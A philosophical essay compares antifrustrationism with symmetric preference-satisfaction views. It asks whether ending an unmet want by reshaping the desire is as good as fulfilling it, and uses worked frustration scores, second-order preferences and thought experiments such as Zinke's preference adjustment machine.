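# Reducing preference frustration by reshaping desires rather than satisfying them

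## What preference frustration is and the two ways to remove it

A preference is frustrated when a person wants something to be the case and it isn't. Suppose Ann has a banana but would rather have an apple. A helper can end her frustration by bringing her an apple or, with enough influence over her tastes, by getting her to prefer the banana. Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* gives this example and a grimmer one, in which Ben is starving to death and a helper can either give him food or make him want to die.

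Hardly anyone minds much about the fruit, but most people would reject the same treatment of Ben. Yet a moral theory based only on whether wants go unmet can't easily distinguish between Ben being fed and Ben coming to want his own death, because either way the unmet want is gone. Philosophers have argued over this difficulty since at least the early 1980s. It matters to any person or institution that aims to reduce frustration.

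Part of the unease about changing desires comes from how they differ from beliefs, which philosophers often describe as a difference in "direction of fit". A belief ought to match the world, so when the two disagree, the belief should change. When a desire doesn't match the world, the person ordinarily tries to change the world. Changing the desire instead reverses this order, which seems to some philosophers like a kind of cheating, similar to rearranging the facts to make one's old opinions true.

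Changing someone's preferences is not always cheating. Zinke also imagines Ann as a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that singing lessons will not fix. A parent who interests her in painting or sport, so that she forgets about pop music, seems to do her a kindness. Later Ann and Ben plan a honeymoon. She wants the mountains and he wants the sea, but they can afford only one trip and insist on taking it together. No change to the world will satisfy them both, so one of them has to come to want something else if neither is to end up frustrated. Such a change can be a deletion, as when Ann stops caring about fame and no new preference takes its place, or a replacement, as when she comes to want to paint instead.

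### A mismatch with the world

A preference, or desire, is an attitude of wanting something to be the case. In everyday English a preference compares two things, but the world can't match a comparison, so philosophers also speak of a preference *that* something be so, as in "Ann prefers that she have an apple." On Zinke's definition, someone's preference that *p* is satisfied if and only if *p*. If *p* is false, the preference is frustrated.

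Under this definition, whether a preference is frustrated does not depend on what the person knows or feels. One of Zinke's examples is a strong preference that the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday. That preference is already either satisfied or frustrated, depending on when the dinosaur died, although nobody will ever find out which.

Suppose a father wants his daughter to have survived a shipwreck. If she drowned, his preference is frustrated, even if a well-meaning neighbour forges a cheerful letter from her or a doctor gives him something for his nerves. If she is alive but he believes reports of her death, his preference is satisfied even though he grieves. Hiding the facts or calming him changes how he feels, but not whether what he wants matches what happened. A drug would end the frustration only if it stopped him caring whether she lived.

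Distraction does not remove the frustration either, at least on the account of preferences in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige 1998). On that account, people can have preferences they are not aware of, because a preference depends on the attitude they would take to a thing if they represented it fully to themselves. A father whose friends keep him busy would still take that attitude.

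Not everyone agrees that frustration in this sense is bad for people. On some theories, only experience can make a life better or worse, so the forged letter and the sedative do help. Some desire theorists object that an unmet want may bother nobody, and hold that a person is harmed instead by getting something she is averse to. These disputes are about whether the mismatch matters, so they don't affect the definition.

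Many theories also restrict which preferences count. A common restriction is to count only intrinsic preferences, which are for things wanted for their own sake. If Ann wants the apple only to quiet her hunger, her preference for the apple doesn't count. Another is to count only ideal preferences, which the philosopher Richard Arneson describes as those a person would have after thorough, calm and fully informed deliberation without errors of reasoning. Both restrictions exclude some odd cases, but Zinke argues that a frustration can still be ended in either of the two ways, because the world can fail to match even a carefully considered wish for something valued in itself, and someone could still change that wish.

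### Antifrustrationism and the symmetric view

Fehige opens his essay by asking how good or bad a world is. He openly makes the strong assumption that the answer depends solely on the preferences in that world and on their satisfaction and frustration. In the preface to *Preferences*, the volume containing the essay, its editors Fehige and Wessels (1998) write that they share the belief, now out of fashion in some quarters, that morality is in essence about welfare, and welfare about preferences. The book grew out of a 1992 conference, and the essay belongs to a symposium on "possible preferences", meaning choices that help settle which preferences will exist at all. Most of the symposium concerns birth and death, where whole bundles of preferences come and go together.

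Fehige holds that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and not having that preference at all are "equally good", while having a frustrated preference is worse than either. He calls this doctrine antifrustrationism. In his best-known illustration, someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives a woman named Kate a pill that makes her wish for that tree to be red. Her new wish is satisfied, but antifrustrationism implies that, other things being equal, she is no better off than if she had never had it.

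Fehige's claim is qualified by "other things being equal." A new taste can bring company and pleasure, and it can serve wants a person already has, but the claim excludes these effects and concerns only the pairing of a want with its object. Opponents answer with more appealing cases, such as introducing a friend to a dish or a hobby that she comes to love, which looks like a benefit. Neither this case nor Kate's cleanly isolates the value of that pairing, because the pleasure of eating may account for some of the force of the friend's case, and the pill and the pointlessness of red trees may account for some of the force of Kate's.

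The rival symmetric preference view counts satisfied preferences as good and frustrated ones as bad, and lets the two offset each other. If one person has ten satisfied desires and one frustrated desire, all equally strong, and another person has no desires, the symmetric view ranks the first life nine units ahead. Fehige's view ranks it one unit behind, because the ten satisfactions add nothing and the frustration still counts. On Fehige's view, losing the wish for an apple is therefore as good for Ann as getting the apple.

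It also makes antifrustrationism a very pessimistic doctrine. A life with every desire satisfied is no better for the person living it than never having existed, and a life with a single frustrated desire is worse. Fehige accepts this, but others have not. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism*, a page of open research questions, lists eight works that criticise the view.

### Singer's ledger

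Peter Singer had reached a similar position by 1980, while working on a different problem. In *Practical Ethics* (1979) he had defended preference utilitarianism, on which an act that goes against a being's preference is wrong unless contrary preferences outweigh it. This appeared to explain why it is wrong to kill a person who wants to go on living. *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?* (McMahan, 2025) describes a gap that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found when he reviewed the book. If other people's preferences can outweigh someone's wish to live, it is unclear why newly created preferences cannot. A killer who also brought a new person into existence, with an equally strong wish to live and equal prospects of fulfilling it, would leave the total unchanged.

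Singer replied that creating a desire and then satisfying it gains nothing. People do not make themselves thirsty just because water is plentiful. A new desire that serves none of the old ones is a lack that someone then has to fill. He compared morality to a ledger in which creating an unsatisfied preference is a debit, and satisfying it cancels the debit without adding any credit. Creating and satisfying new desires therefore cannot outweigh an existing person's wish to live.

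Under the ledger model, satisfying new preferences does not make up for frustrating existing ones. It is much less clear whether the model also counts against eliminating existing preferences. Satisfying a preference cancels its debit, and removing the preference would seem to cancel it too. McMahan allows in a parenthesis that ceasing to have a frustrated desire might perhaps end the privation. Singer seems to need the debit to remain. A person killed painlessly no longer wants to live, so if losing a desire were enough to cancel its debit, the killing would leave no debit behind.

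McMahan's main objection draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional desires, which matter only if the person will stay alive, and categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive to fulfil them. Thirst is usually conditional, and the ledger works tolerably well for it, though McMahan adds that a drink can be an intense pleasure for someone dehydrated enough. A wish to finish a book or raise a child is categorical. Human beings start with no desires and acquire categorical ones only as they mature. If satisfying these merely returned a person to zero, preferences could contribute ill-being or neutrality to a life but never well-being, and no life could be worth living on that basis.

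This objection only points out a consequence that Fehige already accepts. It is more damaging to Singer, who does not think it wrong to have children. Singer avoids that conclusion by adding a second kind of value, found in such things as pleasure, love and knowledge, that counts whether or not it satisfies a preference. McMahan argues that this reopens Hart's gap. If the pleasure in a new life can outweigh the frustrations it will contain, enough pleasure in new lives can also outweigh a victim's wish to go on living. If pleasure can never outweigh a frustrated preference, Singer must accept that having children is wrong.

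### Ranking outcomes and choosing acts

Antifrustrationism ranks states of affairs but does not by itself prescribe actions. The corresponding rule of action is negative preference utilitarianism, on which people should minimize preference frustration. Fehige argues for the ranking in the first section of his essay and only then begins to translate it into moral principles.

Moving from a ranking of states of affairs to a rule for action requires further premises. In *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams (1982) divide utilitarianism into welfarism (judging states of affairs by the welfare in them), sum-ranking (adding up the welfare of different people) and consequentialism (judging acts by the states of affairs they produce). Negative preference utilitarianism has the same structure, but it measures frustration instead of welfare and ranks states of affairs with less of it higher.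 A critic can therefore accept the ranking and reject the rule. For example, she can agree that a world in which Ben has come to want his death contains no more frustration than one in which he has eaten, but still deny that anyone may make him want to die.

Someone who accepts the whole package will find it hard to say what was wrong with the treatment of Ben. Sen and Williams complain that once utilitarians have recorded a person's utility, they have no further direct interest in any information about that person. They compare this to how a study of national petrol consumption treats individual petrol tanks. The information that utilitarians set aside in this way includes how a frustration ended.

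### Rawls's charge and Barry's reply

John Rawls gave the classic statement of the worry about reshaping desires in his contribution to the Sen and Williams volume, where he asked how a society could compare the situations of different people. In the utilitarian scheme he examines, a single function *u*(*x*, *y*), taken from the economist Kenneth Arrow, measures how well off anyone is. Here *x* stands for the goods a person has, and *y* for the features of the person that affect satisfaction, including desires, abilities and character traits. All citizens share the ranking that *u* provides, and each tries to rise in it. A citizen whose *y* is fixed tries to improve *x*, and one whose *x* is fixed tries to improve *y* by changing her own desires and character as far as she can. In the earlier example, getting the apple improves *x* and the change of taste improves *y*.

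Rawls called people who reasoned this way "bare persons" and thought they would have no conception of a good life that was really theirs. They would consider any new convictions and aims, and be ready "even to abandon attachments and loyalties", whenever this promised more satisfaction overall. He also doubted that the picture made psychological sense except to a hedonist such as Henry Sidgwick, who could compare wholly different sets of aims by the agreeable feeling each would bring.

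Barry (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Preference Change*, replied that Rawls's charge is fair only if the claim that satisfying desires is good means that a person should have as many satisfied desires as possible. Barry found it more plausible to read the claim as saying that it is good to satisfy the desires a person actually has. A utilitarian who accepts this reading favours satisfying existing desires but is neutral about creating new ones that will be satisfied. This parallels a slogan from population ethics, whose adherents favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

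Barry illustrates the point with a film comedy. An unsuccessful songwriter makes a pact with the Devil for success, and the Devil puts him into the body of a famous rock star while somebody else takes over his old life, including his house and wife. The songwriter complains that this is not what he bargained for, and Barry thinks he is right, since he wanted his songs to be hits and everything else to stay the same. In *Actual Preferences, Actual People*, Goodin (1991) makes the related argument that maximizing want-satisfaction as such treats wants as if they existed independently of people and had moral claims of their own, when they belong to particular people.

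Rawls's charge was aimed at utilitarians who add up satisfaction, and only part of it applies to those who subtract frustration. An antifrustrationist has no reason to adopt new convictions merely because the world already suits them, but she does have a reason to give up an attachment that the world keeps frustrating. Barry's reply would remove that reason, though philosophers have found it difficult to build into a general theory of well-being. Neither Barry nor Fehige sees anything gained by manufacturing satisfied desires, but they disagree about Ann. For Barry, what matters is satisfying the wants she actually has, so talking her out of wanting the apple does nothing for her. On Fehige's ranking, talking her out of it leaves her exactly as well off as getting the apple would.

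## How a frustration score treats fulfilling, deleting and replacing a preference

The tie between getting the apple and losing the wish for it is easier to examine with numbers. Give each preference a strength, a positive number that is larger the more the person wants the thing. The frustration score, *F*, is then

*F* = the sum of the strengths of all preferences that exist and are frustrated.

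A lower score is better, and zero is the best possible. The symmetric view also needs *S*, the summed strength of the satisfied preferences, and ranks situations by the balance

*B* = *S* − *F*.

In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) states the symmetric view in almost this form, counting only desires for things wanted for their own sake. Heathwood also counts a desire as satisfied only if the person still has it when the desired thing happens, so someone who longs for fame today and becomes famous tomorrow, after losing interest, gains nothing.

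Fehige's doctrine includes no rule for adding preferences up, so *F* is only one way to quantify it and assumes a common scale of strength. But the tie in Ann's case doesn't depend on the addition, and it holds whatever number her wish is given.

In most practical decisions, minimizing *F* and maximizing *B* lead to the same choice. Let *T* be the total strength of all preferences, satisfied and frustrated together. Then *S* = *T* − *F*, so *B* = *T* − 2*F*. If an act leaves everyone's preferences unchanged, *T* stays fixed, and lowering *F* by one unit raises *B* by two. A charity choosing between two villages for a new well could therefore use either quantity. The choices can differ only when an act changes which preferences exist or how strong they are.

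### One unmet want and three ways to end it

Suppose Clara wants to study medicine (preference A, strength 5), but no medical school has admitted her. She wants to keep living in her home town, and she does (B, strength 3). She also wishes she were taller (C, strength 2). Her frustration score is 5 + 2 = 7 and her balance is 3 − 7 = −4. Suppose also, for now, that she has no preferences about her own preferences. A helper can fulfil A, delete it or replace it.

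| What the helper does | *S* | *F* | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 7 | −4 |
| Gets her into medical school (fulfils A) | 8 | 2 | +6 |
| Gets her to stop wanting to study medicine (deletes A) | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Gets her to want, with strength 10, the office job she already has (replaces A with D) | 13 | 2 | +11 |

All three acts lower the frustration score from 7 to 2, so a helper who cares only about *F*, or a machine that acts on it, will choose whichever takes the least time and money. If an afternoon of discouraging conversations lowers *F* as much as medical school does, the helper has a reason to prefer it to years of fees and teaching.

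The symmetric view does distinguish between the three. Fulfilling a frustrated preference of strength *s* raises the balance by 2*s*, because it removes a loss of *s* and adds a gain of *s*. Deleting the preference raises the balance by only *s*. So if the costs are equal, a helper who wants the highest balance will send Clara to medical school rather than talk her out of wanting to go.

Replacement creates a problem for the symmetric view. Swapping a frustrated preference of strength *s* for a satisfied one of strength *r* raises the balance by *s* + *r*, which is more than fulfilment achieves whenever *r* is greater than *s*. Had Clara come to want her office job with strength 4, her balance would have been +5, compared with +6 from medical school. At strength 5 the two would have been equal. The view therefore favours fulfilling Clara's ambition over replacing it only when the replacement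 would be weaker. If she could go to medical school and also come to love some other part of her present life with strength 10, her balance would be +16. On this view, then, the main gain comes from adding strong satisfied preferences, whether or not an old one is removed.

A helper guided by *F* has no such reason to add preferences, but it does have a reason to delete them, even some that are currently satisfied. Clara lives in her home town now, but suppose there is a one in ten chance that she will have to leave. Keeping preference B then adds 0.3 (a tenth of 3) to her expected frustration score, and deleting it would avoid that increase. All else equal, any risk of future frustration means that deleting a satisfied preference gives a better expected score than keeping it. On the symmetric view, preference B is worth keeping as long as she is more likely to stay than to leave, and its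 expected contribution here is +2.4.

Weakening a preference works like deleting part of it. If Clara's wish to study medicine fades from strength 5 to strength 1, her frustration score drops from 7 to 3, even though her prospects haven't changed.

### Whether an unmet want is worse than none

On both views, deleting A is better than doing nothing because both treat a frustrated preference as worse than no preference. The philosopher Shelly Kagan has questioned that assumption. He argues that someone who doesn't get what she wants misses out on a good thing, which is different from suffering a bad one. If he is right, only *S* matters. Clara is at 3 whether the helper deletes A or does nothing, so deleting it doesn't benefit her.

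Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, answers with two cases in which the day is not sunny. In the first you don't care about the weather, and in the second you want sun. The first case contains nothing good or bad for you, so it is neutral. The second seems worse, and anything worse than neutral must contain something bad rather than merely lack something good. Heathwood treats an example from Wayne Sumner the same way. Sumner imagines someone drinking a decent red wine while wishing for a finer one, and thinks that missing the finer wine is only the absence of something good. Heathwood removes the decent wine and compares two people who have no wine, one who wants none and one who wishes for the fine one.

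Each of these pairs compares an unmet want with its deletion, since the weather or the empty glass stays the same and only the want differs. Anyone who agrees with Heathwood about them therefore accepts that deletion can be an improvement, without having to accept antifrustrationism. However, the cases may get some of their force from disappointment, because it is hard to picture someone wanting sun without also picturing her disappointed. If someone has a frustrated wish about which day the last dinosaur died, and will never find out or feel let down, it is much less obvious that having the wish is worse than having no wish.

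Heathwood tentatively leans towards the view that harm comes from aversions rather than frustrated desires. On that view, deleting a frustrated desire doesn't reduce harm unless it also removes an aversion. But aversions, like frustrated desires, can be remedied by changing either the world or the person. If you are averse to clouds, a helper could in principle disperse the clouds or remove your aversion to them.

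### The preference adjustment machine

Zinke gives the most extreme version of replacement in a thought experiment aimed at what she calls liberal preference utilitarianism. On this view, people should maximize preference satisfaction, and it doesn't matter whether they do so by changing the facts or the preferences. She contrasts this with a "world-directed" version that counts only the satisfaction of preferences people already have.

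Her preference adjustment machine first deletes every preference that the world does not satisfy, then creates preferences of the greatest possible strength for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, Ann comes out strongly wanting it to be even. If everyone goes through the machine, everyone ends up wanting the world to be as it is. Liberal preference utilitarians seem bound to say that this is the best outcome available, and that each of us has a duty to plug in ourselves and others.

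Zinke finds this hard to accept, though she tells readers who aren't bothered by it that they can stop reading, since they already hold the liberal view. She adds that the discomfort remains even if the machine is only allowed to redirect existing preferences, not create new ones. So the objection can't just be that the machine creates artificial wants.

An antifrustrationist needs only the first step, which removes Clara's frustrated preferences. She no longer wants to study medicine or to be taller, and she still wants to live in her home town, where she lives, so her frustration score is zero. The second step would raise her balance of satisfied over frustrated preferences as high as the machine could manage, but it can't improve on a frustration score of zero. It could even do harm, because a passionate wish that the number of fish be even becomes frustrated as soon as another fish hatches,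 so the machine would have to keep readjusting her.

A person who leaves the machine after the first step keeps only the wants that the world already happened to satisfy. This may look more modest than continuing, since she acquires no strange enthusiasms and every want she has left was hers before. Someone with a comfortable life might come out nearly unchanged, while someone who had been denied almost everything would come out wanting almost nothing. Both would score zero, as would a Clara who had become a doctor, grown taller and stayed at home. On the symmetric view, that Clara has a balance of +10 and the Clara who went through the first step has +3, so a symmetric theorist can at least say that the deletions were a poor substitute for getting what she wanted.

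### What the drug and the red tree test

Philosophers often reject manufactured satisfaction because of an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which Zinke quotes as a milder case than her machine. Parfit tells you he is about to make your life go better by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will give you ample supplies so that you can fulfil it at once.

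Suppose each morning's desire for the drug has strength 10. On the symmetric view, fulfilling it every day for a year adds 3,650 to your balance, which could easily exceed everything else in your life. Yet few people would think the injection had done them any good. On the frustration score, a fulfilled desire adds nothing, and a late delivery adds a frustration of strength 10. Antifrustrationists therefore agree with most people, without needing a special rule about addiction.

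Fehige's case of Kate and the tree near the Sydney Opera House has the same structure. If someone only paints the tree red, nothing changes for Kate, because she doesn't care what colour it is. If someone only gives her a pill that makes her want the tree to be red, the tree stays green and she is worse off, because she now has a frustrated wish. Doing both leaves her as well off as she was at the start. The paint is good for her only because it prevents the frustration that the pill would otherwise have caused.

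Defenders of the symmetric view don't have to concede this. Heathwood sets Parfit's drug aside but discusses a similar case, in which late-night advertising makes someone desperate to own a vacuum-powered haircutting device. Often the buyer will lose interest as soon as the device arrives, so by the timing condition there was no satisfaction to count. Or the buyer may have spent money needed for other things and be worse off overall. But if the buyer is glad to have the device and no such damage follows, Heathwood says the buyer is better off, and that it would be paternalistic to deny this just because the desire had a dubious origin. The same reasoning would make Kate slightly better off with her red tree, though this is harder to believe because she may never see the tree, whereas the buyer enjoys using the device.

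The drug and tree cases both involve creating a preference. They count against the symmetric view, but they don't show that deleting a preference is as good as fulfilling it. Reversing the tree case tests that claim. Kate already wishes the tree were red, but it is green, and someone could either paint it or give her a pill that ends the wish. The pill seems fine here, and perhaps better than the paint, since it leaves the tree alone. But Kate might instead wish for her sick son to recover. If we leave his own preferences out of the count, a pill that ended her wish would lower the frustration score exactly as much as his recovery would, though hardly anyone would think the pill did as much for her.

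In the reverse of Parfit's case, an addict who craves a drug and can't get it would probably be grateful to lose the craving, and clinics try to bring that about. So deleting a preference isn't always objectionable. People's judgements about deletion depend on what the preference is for, but *F* includes only the preference's strength and whether it is frustrated.

Richard Arneson devised a case that combines deletion with creation. A man has a spouse, friends, a career in philosophy and a love of mountain biking. A pill would remove all these desires and leave him wanting only things he can have plenty of, such as casual sex, sermons, mindless work and television. The essay *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* changes the new desire to an obsessive and happy interest in reading science, for which the man abandons his family and career. It also stipulates that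 his life would have been very satisfying without the pill. On the symmetric view he should still take the pill, because the new satisfactions are larger.

The essay directs this case at theories that add up well-being, but it is awkward for a frustration score too. Even a very satisfying life contains a few frustrated wishes. Perhaps the man would have liked to publish one more book. If the pill removes that wish and everything he wants afterwards is available, his frustration score falls to zero, so taking the pill scores better than refusing it. A pill that removed all his desires without replacing them would score equally well. The happiness of his existing life makes no difference, because the score counts only frustrated desires.

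### What a defender can reply

Antifrustrationists can point out that fulfilling and deleting a preference score the same only when all else is equal, which is rare. Suppose a friend of Clara's has a preference of strength 4 that they study medicine together. Clara satisfies it by going to medical school. If she loses interest in medicine instead, she frustrates it, and the combined score is 6 rather than 2. Similar effects are much larger for the starving Ben. Food stops his hunger pains and lets him pursue everything else he cares about, whereas persuading him to want death leaves him in pain that he presumably still wants to end.

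This reply is correct but incomplete, because side effects can also favour deletion. If the nearest medical school is far from Clara's home town, fulfilling A frustrates B and gives her a score of 5, while deleting A leaves her score at 2. Even the symmetric view then favours deletion, by +1 to 0. When a side effect does count against deletion, it frustrates some further preference, which the helper could also delete. If the helper talks the friend out of wanting company, the combined score is 2 again. The defence therefore depends on deletion being difficult and messy. It works well against a helper with ordinary powers of persuasion, but poorly if the helper can remove any number of preferences cleanly.

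*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* lists several less direct drawbacks of deletion that a utilitarian could cite. We can rarely be confident that changing someone without her consent will leave her better off, ignoring consent in one case weakens the habit of respecting it in others, and people who fear manipulation stop cooperating. The essay accepts these as good practical reasons not to try to give the man his pill, but objects that they are compatible with the original judgement that the pill would be better for him.

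The other main reply is that ranking outcomes is different from choosing acts. An antifrustrationist can keep the ranking and add a constraint, a rule that forbids certain acts even when they would lead to a better outcome. According to the essay, this is odd because the constraint would stop us from doing what is better for a person, supposedly out of respect for them. The essay also notes that a rule against manipulating people yourself gives you no reason to stop someone else from doing it, although the rule could be widened to cover that.

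The first of these objections has less force against an antifrustrationist than against a symmetric theorist. When the helper can fulfil A as easily as delete it, deletion is no better for Clara than fulfilment, so a rule against deletion only breaks a tie and leaves her no worse off. A symmetric theorist who forbids replacement has to accept +6 instead of +11, and the loss could be far larger if the new preference were stronger.

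A symmetric theorist might try to avoid that problem by denying that someone's wants before a drastic change can be weighed against her wants afterwards. Arneson says of his pill that if a friend swallowed it by accident, we should be "neither glad nor sad" on balance for the friend's sake. But then, as noted in the essay, we would have no reason to prevent such accidents. Denying that the wants can be compared does little to help an antifrustrationist, because deleting a want doesn't require weighing it against a new one.

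The constraint is harder for the antifrustrationist to defend when fulfilment is unavailable. If no medical school will ever take Clara, a helper can either leave her score at 7 or lower it to 2 by changing what she wants. A helper who refuses to change what she wants needs a reason that outweighs five units of frustration. Zinke suspects that the usual reasons, such as Clara's autonomy or her being the author of her own preferences, have no natural place in a theory on which only preference satisfaction matters. They fit no better in a theory on which only frustration matters. A reason from within the theory would have to be another preference, and the obvious candidate is a wish by Clara that nobody tamper with what she wants.

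## Whether preferences about one's own preferences block the change

Most people don't want others to change their desires. This is a second-order preference, meaning a preference about one's own preferences. Suppose Clara wants to study medicine and also wants nobody to interfere with that ambition. A helper who removes the ambition ends one frustration but causes another.

Clara's second-order preference, H, has strength 4. Nobody has yet altered A, her wish to study medicine, so H is satisfied and her frustration score is still 7. If a helper deletes A but leaves H alone, the score drops by 5 for A and rises by 4 for H, which is now frustrated. The total is 6, including the 2 for her wish to be taller. Getting her into medical school still brings the score down to 2, because it leaves A unaltered and so H stays satisfied.

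Fulfilling A therefore no longer ties with deleting it, and even a very weak H would break the tie. H protects Clara much less if no medical school will take her. The helper must then choose between leaving her frustration at 7 and lowering it to 6 by deleting A, so deletion scores better. The helper would have no reason to delete A only if H were at least as strong as the frustration that deletion removes, which here is 5.

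Second-order preferences can also favour a change. An addict whose craving has strength 10 may want, with strength 6, to stop craving. Without the drug the addict's score is 16, and removing the craving brings it to zero. Kate probably wouldn't mind losing a wish about the colour of a tree, but she would be appalled at the idea of no longer caring whether her son recovers. The score includes only strength and frustration, but it can reflect some of the difference people see between these cases if the people in them have the right second-order preferences.

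### Desires that the examples leave out

*Hidden Desires* (Yu 2022) argues that people usually do have preferences about their own preferences, and that philosophers overlook them because descriptions of thought experiments leave them out. Its main case, borrowed from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, is about Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and has one set of tests left to take. She could take the tests and become an astronaut, or swallow a pill that permanently replaces her ambition with an equally strong desire for her current job. The symmetric view seems to imply that both options are equally good for her, yet intuitively she should take the tests.

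Yu's explanation is that Faith probably has other desires that the pill would frustrate. She may want to keep the desires that make her who she is, or not to have her psychology changed by artificial means. She may also want a meaningful life, which on the account Yu favours involves working towards goals and achieving them. She can have these desires without consciously thinking about them. For example, a lifelong Boston Red Sox fan wants to keep wanting the team to win if the prospect of losing interest makes her unhappy and she avoids anything that might cause it.

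Any one of these desires is enough to make becoming an astronaut better for Faith than taking the pill. Yu gives her ambition a strength of 5 and a single hidden desire a strength of 3. If Faith becomes an astronaut, she satisfies both and gains 8. If she takes the pill, she gains 5 from the new desire but loses 3 from the hidden one, which leaves her with 2.

The defence only works for people who have desires about their own preferences, and only for the preferences they want to keep. As Yu points out, someone can want potato chips without wanting to go on wanting them. A desire not to have one's preferences changed artificially doesn't rule out every way of changing them either. People who would worry about a drug that made them enjoy classical music don't mind coming to enjoy it because their friends keep playing it. Clara might object strongly to a pill but hardly at all to an afternoon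 of discouraging conversations, though either could end her wish to study medicine.

Second-order preferences may not protect animals from having their desires reshaped. In *MichaelStJules's Quick takes*, a thread of short philosophical posts, St Jules (2019) considers a cow and calf who are distressed because someone has separated them. St Jules thinks the right response is to reunite them, not to drug or fool them until they feel better. St Jules uses the example against theories that value only feelings, but it also raises a problem for relying on second-order preferences. If someone could remove the animals' attachment to each other, second-order preferences couldn't explain why reuniting them would be better, because a cow presumably has no wish to keep her attachments.

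### Changing the highest preference first

Zinke considers a generous version of the defence, in which somewhat idealized people may have preferences at every level. First-order preferences are about the world, and higher-order preferences are about preferences at lower levels. For example, she says she very strongly prefers that no neuroscientist change her preference not to commit suicide today.

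Zinke replies that higher-order preferences only determine the order of the changes. Before altering Ann's wish to be a pop star, a parent has to alter Ann's wish that nobody interfere with it. If a third-order preference protects the second-order one, the parent has to start there, and if the hierarchy has no top, all the changes have to happen at once. Zinke admits that this would be demanding in practice, but she is asking which outcomes are better, not what anyone could be expected to do.

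In Clara's case the helper first removes H. This leaves A untouched, so H is satisfied for as long as it exists, and her score stays at 7. The helper then removes A, and her score falls to 2. The helper never frustrates a preference that Clara has at the time, although a calm and well-informed Clara might have refused the whole procedure beforehand. Removing A first would lead to the same final score, taking it from 7 to 6 and then to 2, so starting with H only spares her an interval of frustration. This reasoning assumes that an erased preference no longer counts, which some philosophers deny.

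The table gives the frustration score and the symmetric balance for each course of action. D is again a preference of strength 10 for the office job she already has.

| What the helper does | *F* | *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 0 |
| Fulfils A | 2 | +10 |
| Deletes A, leaves H | 6 | −3 |
| Replaces A with D, leaves H | 6 | +7 |
| Deletes H, then A | 2 | +1 |
| Deletes H, then replaces A with D | 2 | +11 |

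H is a stronger barrier to deleting A alone on the symmetric view. Frustrating H turns a gain of 4 into a loss of 4, so deleting A alone takes Clara from 0 to −3, and it leaves her worse off whenever H is more than half as strong as A. Deleting H first also removes a gain, since H is satisfied. Deleting both leaves her only one unit better off than doing nothing, and if H had strength 6 it would leave her one unit worse off. On the frustration score, the helper can delete H without making the score worse, however strong H is.

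Second-order preferences might instead serve as a test of whether a person's desires fit together. *The Desire Machine*, an essay about a device that makes people want everything that happens, examines such a proposal. Under that proposal, among other things, nobody should want something while also wanting not to want it, and a change of desire is rational only if it makes the person's existing desires more coherent. Entering the machine would not be rational by this standard, because it would be too big a break from those desires.

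One objection in the essay is that the changes between age five and adulthood are also too big, though nothing is wrong with them. Another is that a person with no desires has a perfectly coherent set of desires. The second is worse for an antifrustrationist, because once A and H are both gone, Clara has no conflict between levels. A helper who then removed all her other preferences would leave her completely coherent, with a frustration score of zero.

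### Preferences that refer to themselves

Zinke's reply works only if every preference has a place in the hierarchy, and in a footnote she raises a possible exception. Someone might prefer that nobody interfere with any of their preferences, including this one. A preference that is partly about itself belongs to no level, so an editor can't avoid violating it by changing a higher preference first, and removing it also violates it. Zinke leaves open whether such preferences make sense. Even if they do, she argues, satisfying all the person's other preferences might outweigh the harm of violating this one.

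The frustration score as defined doesn't count the violation, because it counts only preferences that exist, and this one is gone once the editor has finished. An antifrustrationist who wants the violation to matter has to add a penalty for the act of removal. Suppose she does, and that in place of H Clara has a self-referential wish, with strength 6, that nobody alter any of her preferences. Deleting only A would then give her a score of 8, with 2 for her height and 6 for the violated wish. That is worse than the 7 she has with no change, so the helper should not delete only A. But deleting both A and C, her wish to be taller, would give her a score of 6, which is better.

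The wish rules out the smaller intervention but permits the larger one, because violating it adds the same amount of frustration however many preferences the helper changes. A separate wish of the same strength against each alteration would block both. A single wish would need a strength of at least 7, equal to all her present frustration, to rule out every deletion. The more frustrated a person is, the stronger this wish has to be to protect her preferences from a helper.

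### Paying for the violation with new desires

Zinke's footnote is about a theory that maximizes satisfaction, under which an editor can offset a violation by creating satisfied desires. Yu considers an objection of this kind, in which for each hidden desire Faith's pill frustrates, it also creates a satisfied "counter-desire", such as a desire to have her psychology changed artificially. If the counter-desire has strength 3, like the hidden desire, the pill is worth 5 to her and becoming an astronaut is still worth 8.

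If the counter-desire has strength 6, the two options are equal. Yu accepts that Faith then has no stronger self-interested reason to become an astronaut, though she might have a reason of another kind, such as self-respect. Yu considers this implication a small enough problem to accept. The problem grows if the counter-desire is stronger than 6, because the pill is then better for her, and the theory sets no limit on how strong an implanted desire can be.

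The counter-desire does not change the frustration score, whether its strength is 3 or 300. Taking the pill leaves Faith with a score of 3 from her frustrated hidden desire, while becoming an astronaut leaves her with a score of 0.

St Jules generalises from this in a 2020 post, arguing that antifrustrationism "in some sense overrides interests less than symmetric views". A symmetric view can favour creating and satisfying new preferences against people's wishes, which St Jules thinks undermines the respect for autonomy that made preference-based theories appealing. If new satisfied preferences add no value, they can't compensate for violating existing ones, including a wish not to be manipulated.

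The post supports this with a pair of choices. In one, a person either has an existing interest fully satisfied, or has it less than fully satisfied but acquires a new interest that is satisfied. Suppose the existing interest is a wish of strength 4 not to be manipulated, and the new one is an implanted enthusiasm of strength 10. The person's balance is +4 without the implant and 10 − 4 = +6 with it. The implant is therefore better on the symmetric view, even though its whole benefit comes from an interest that would not otherwise have existed. Frustration is 0 without the implant and 4 with it, so leaving the person alone is better under antifrustrationism.

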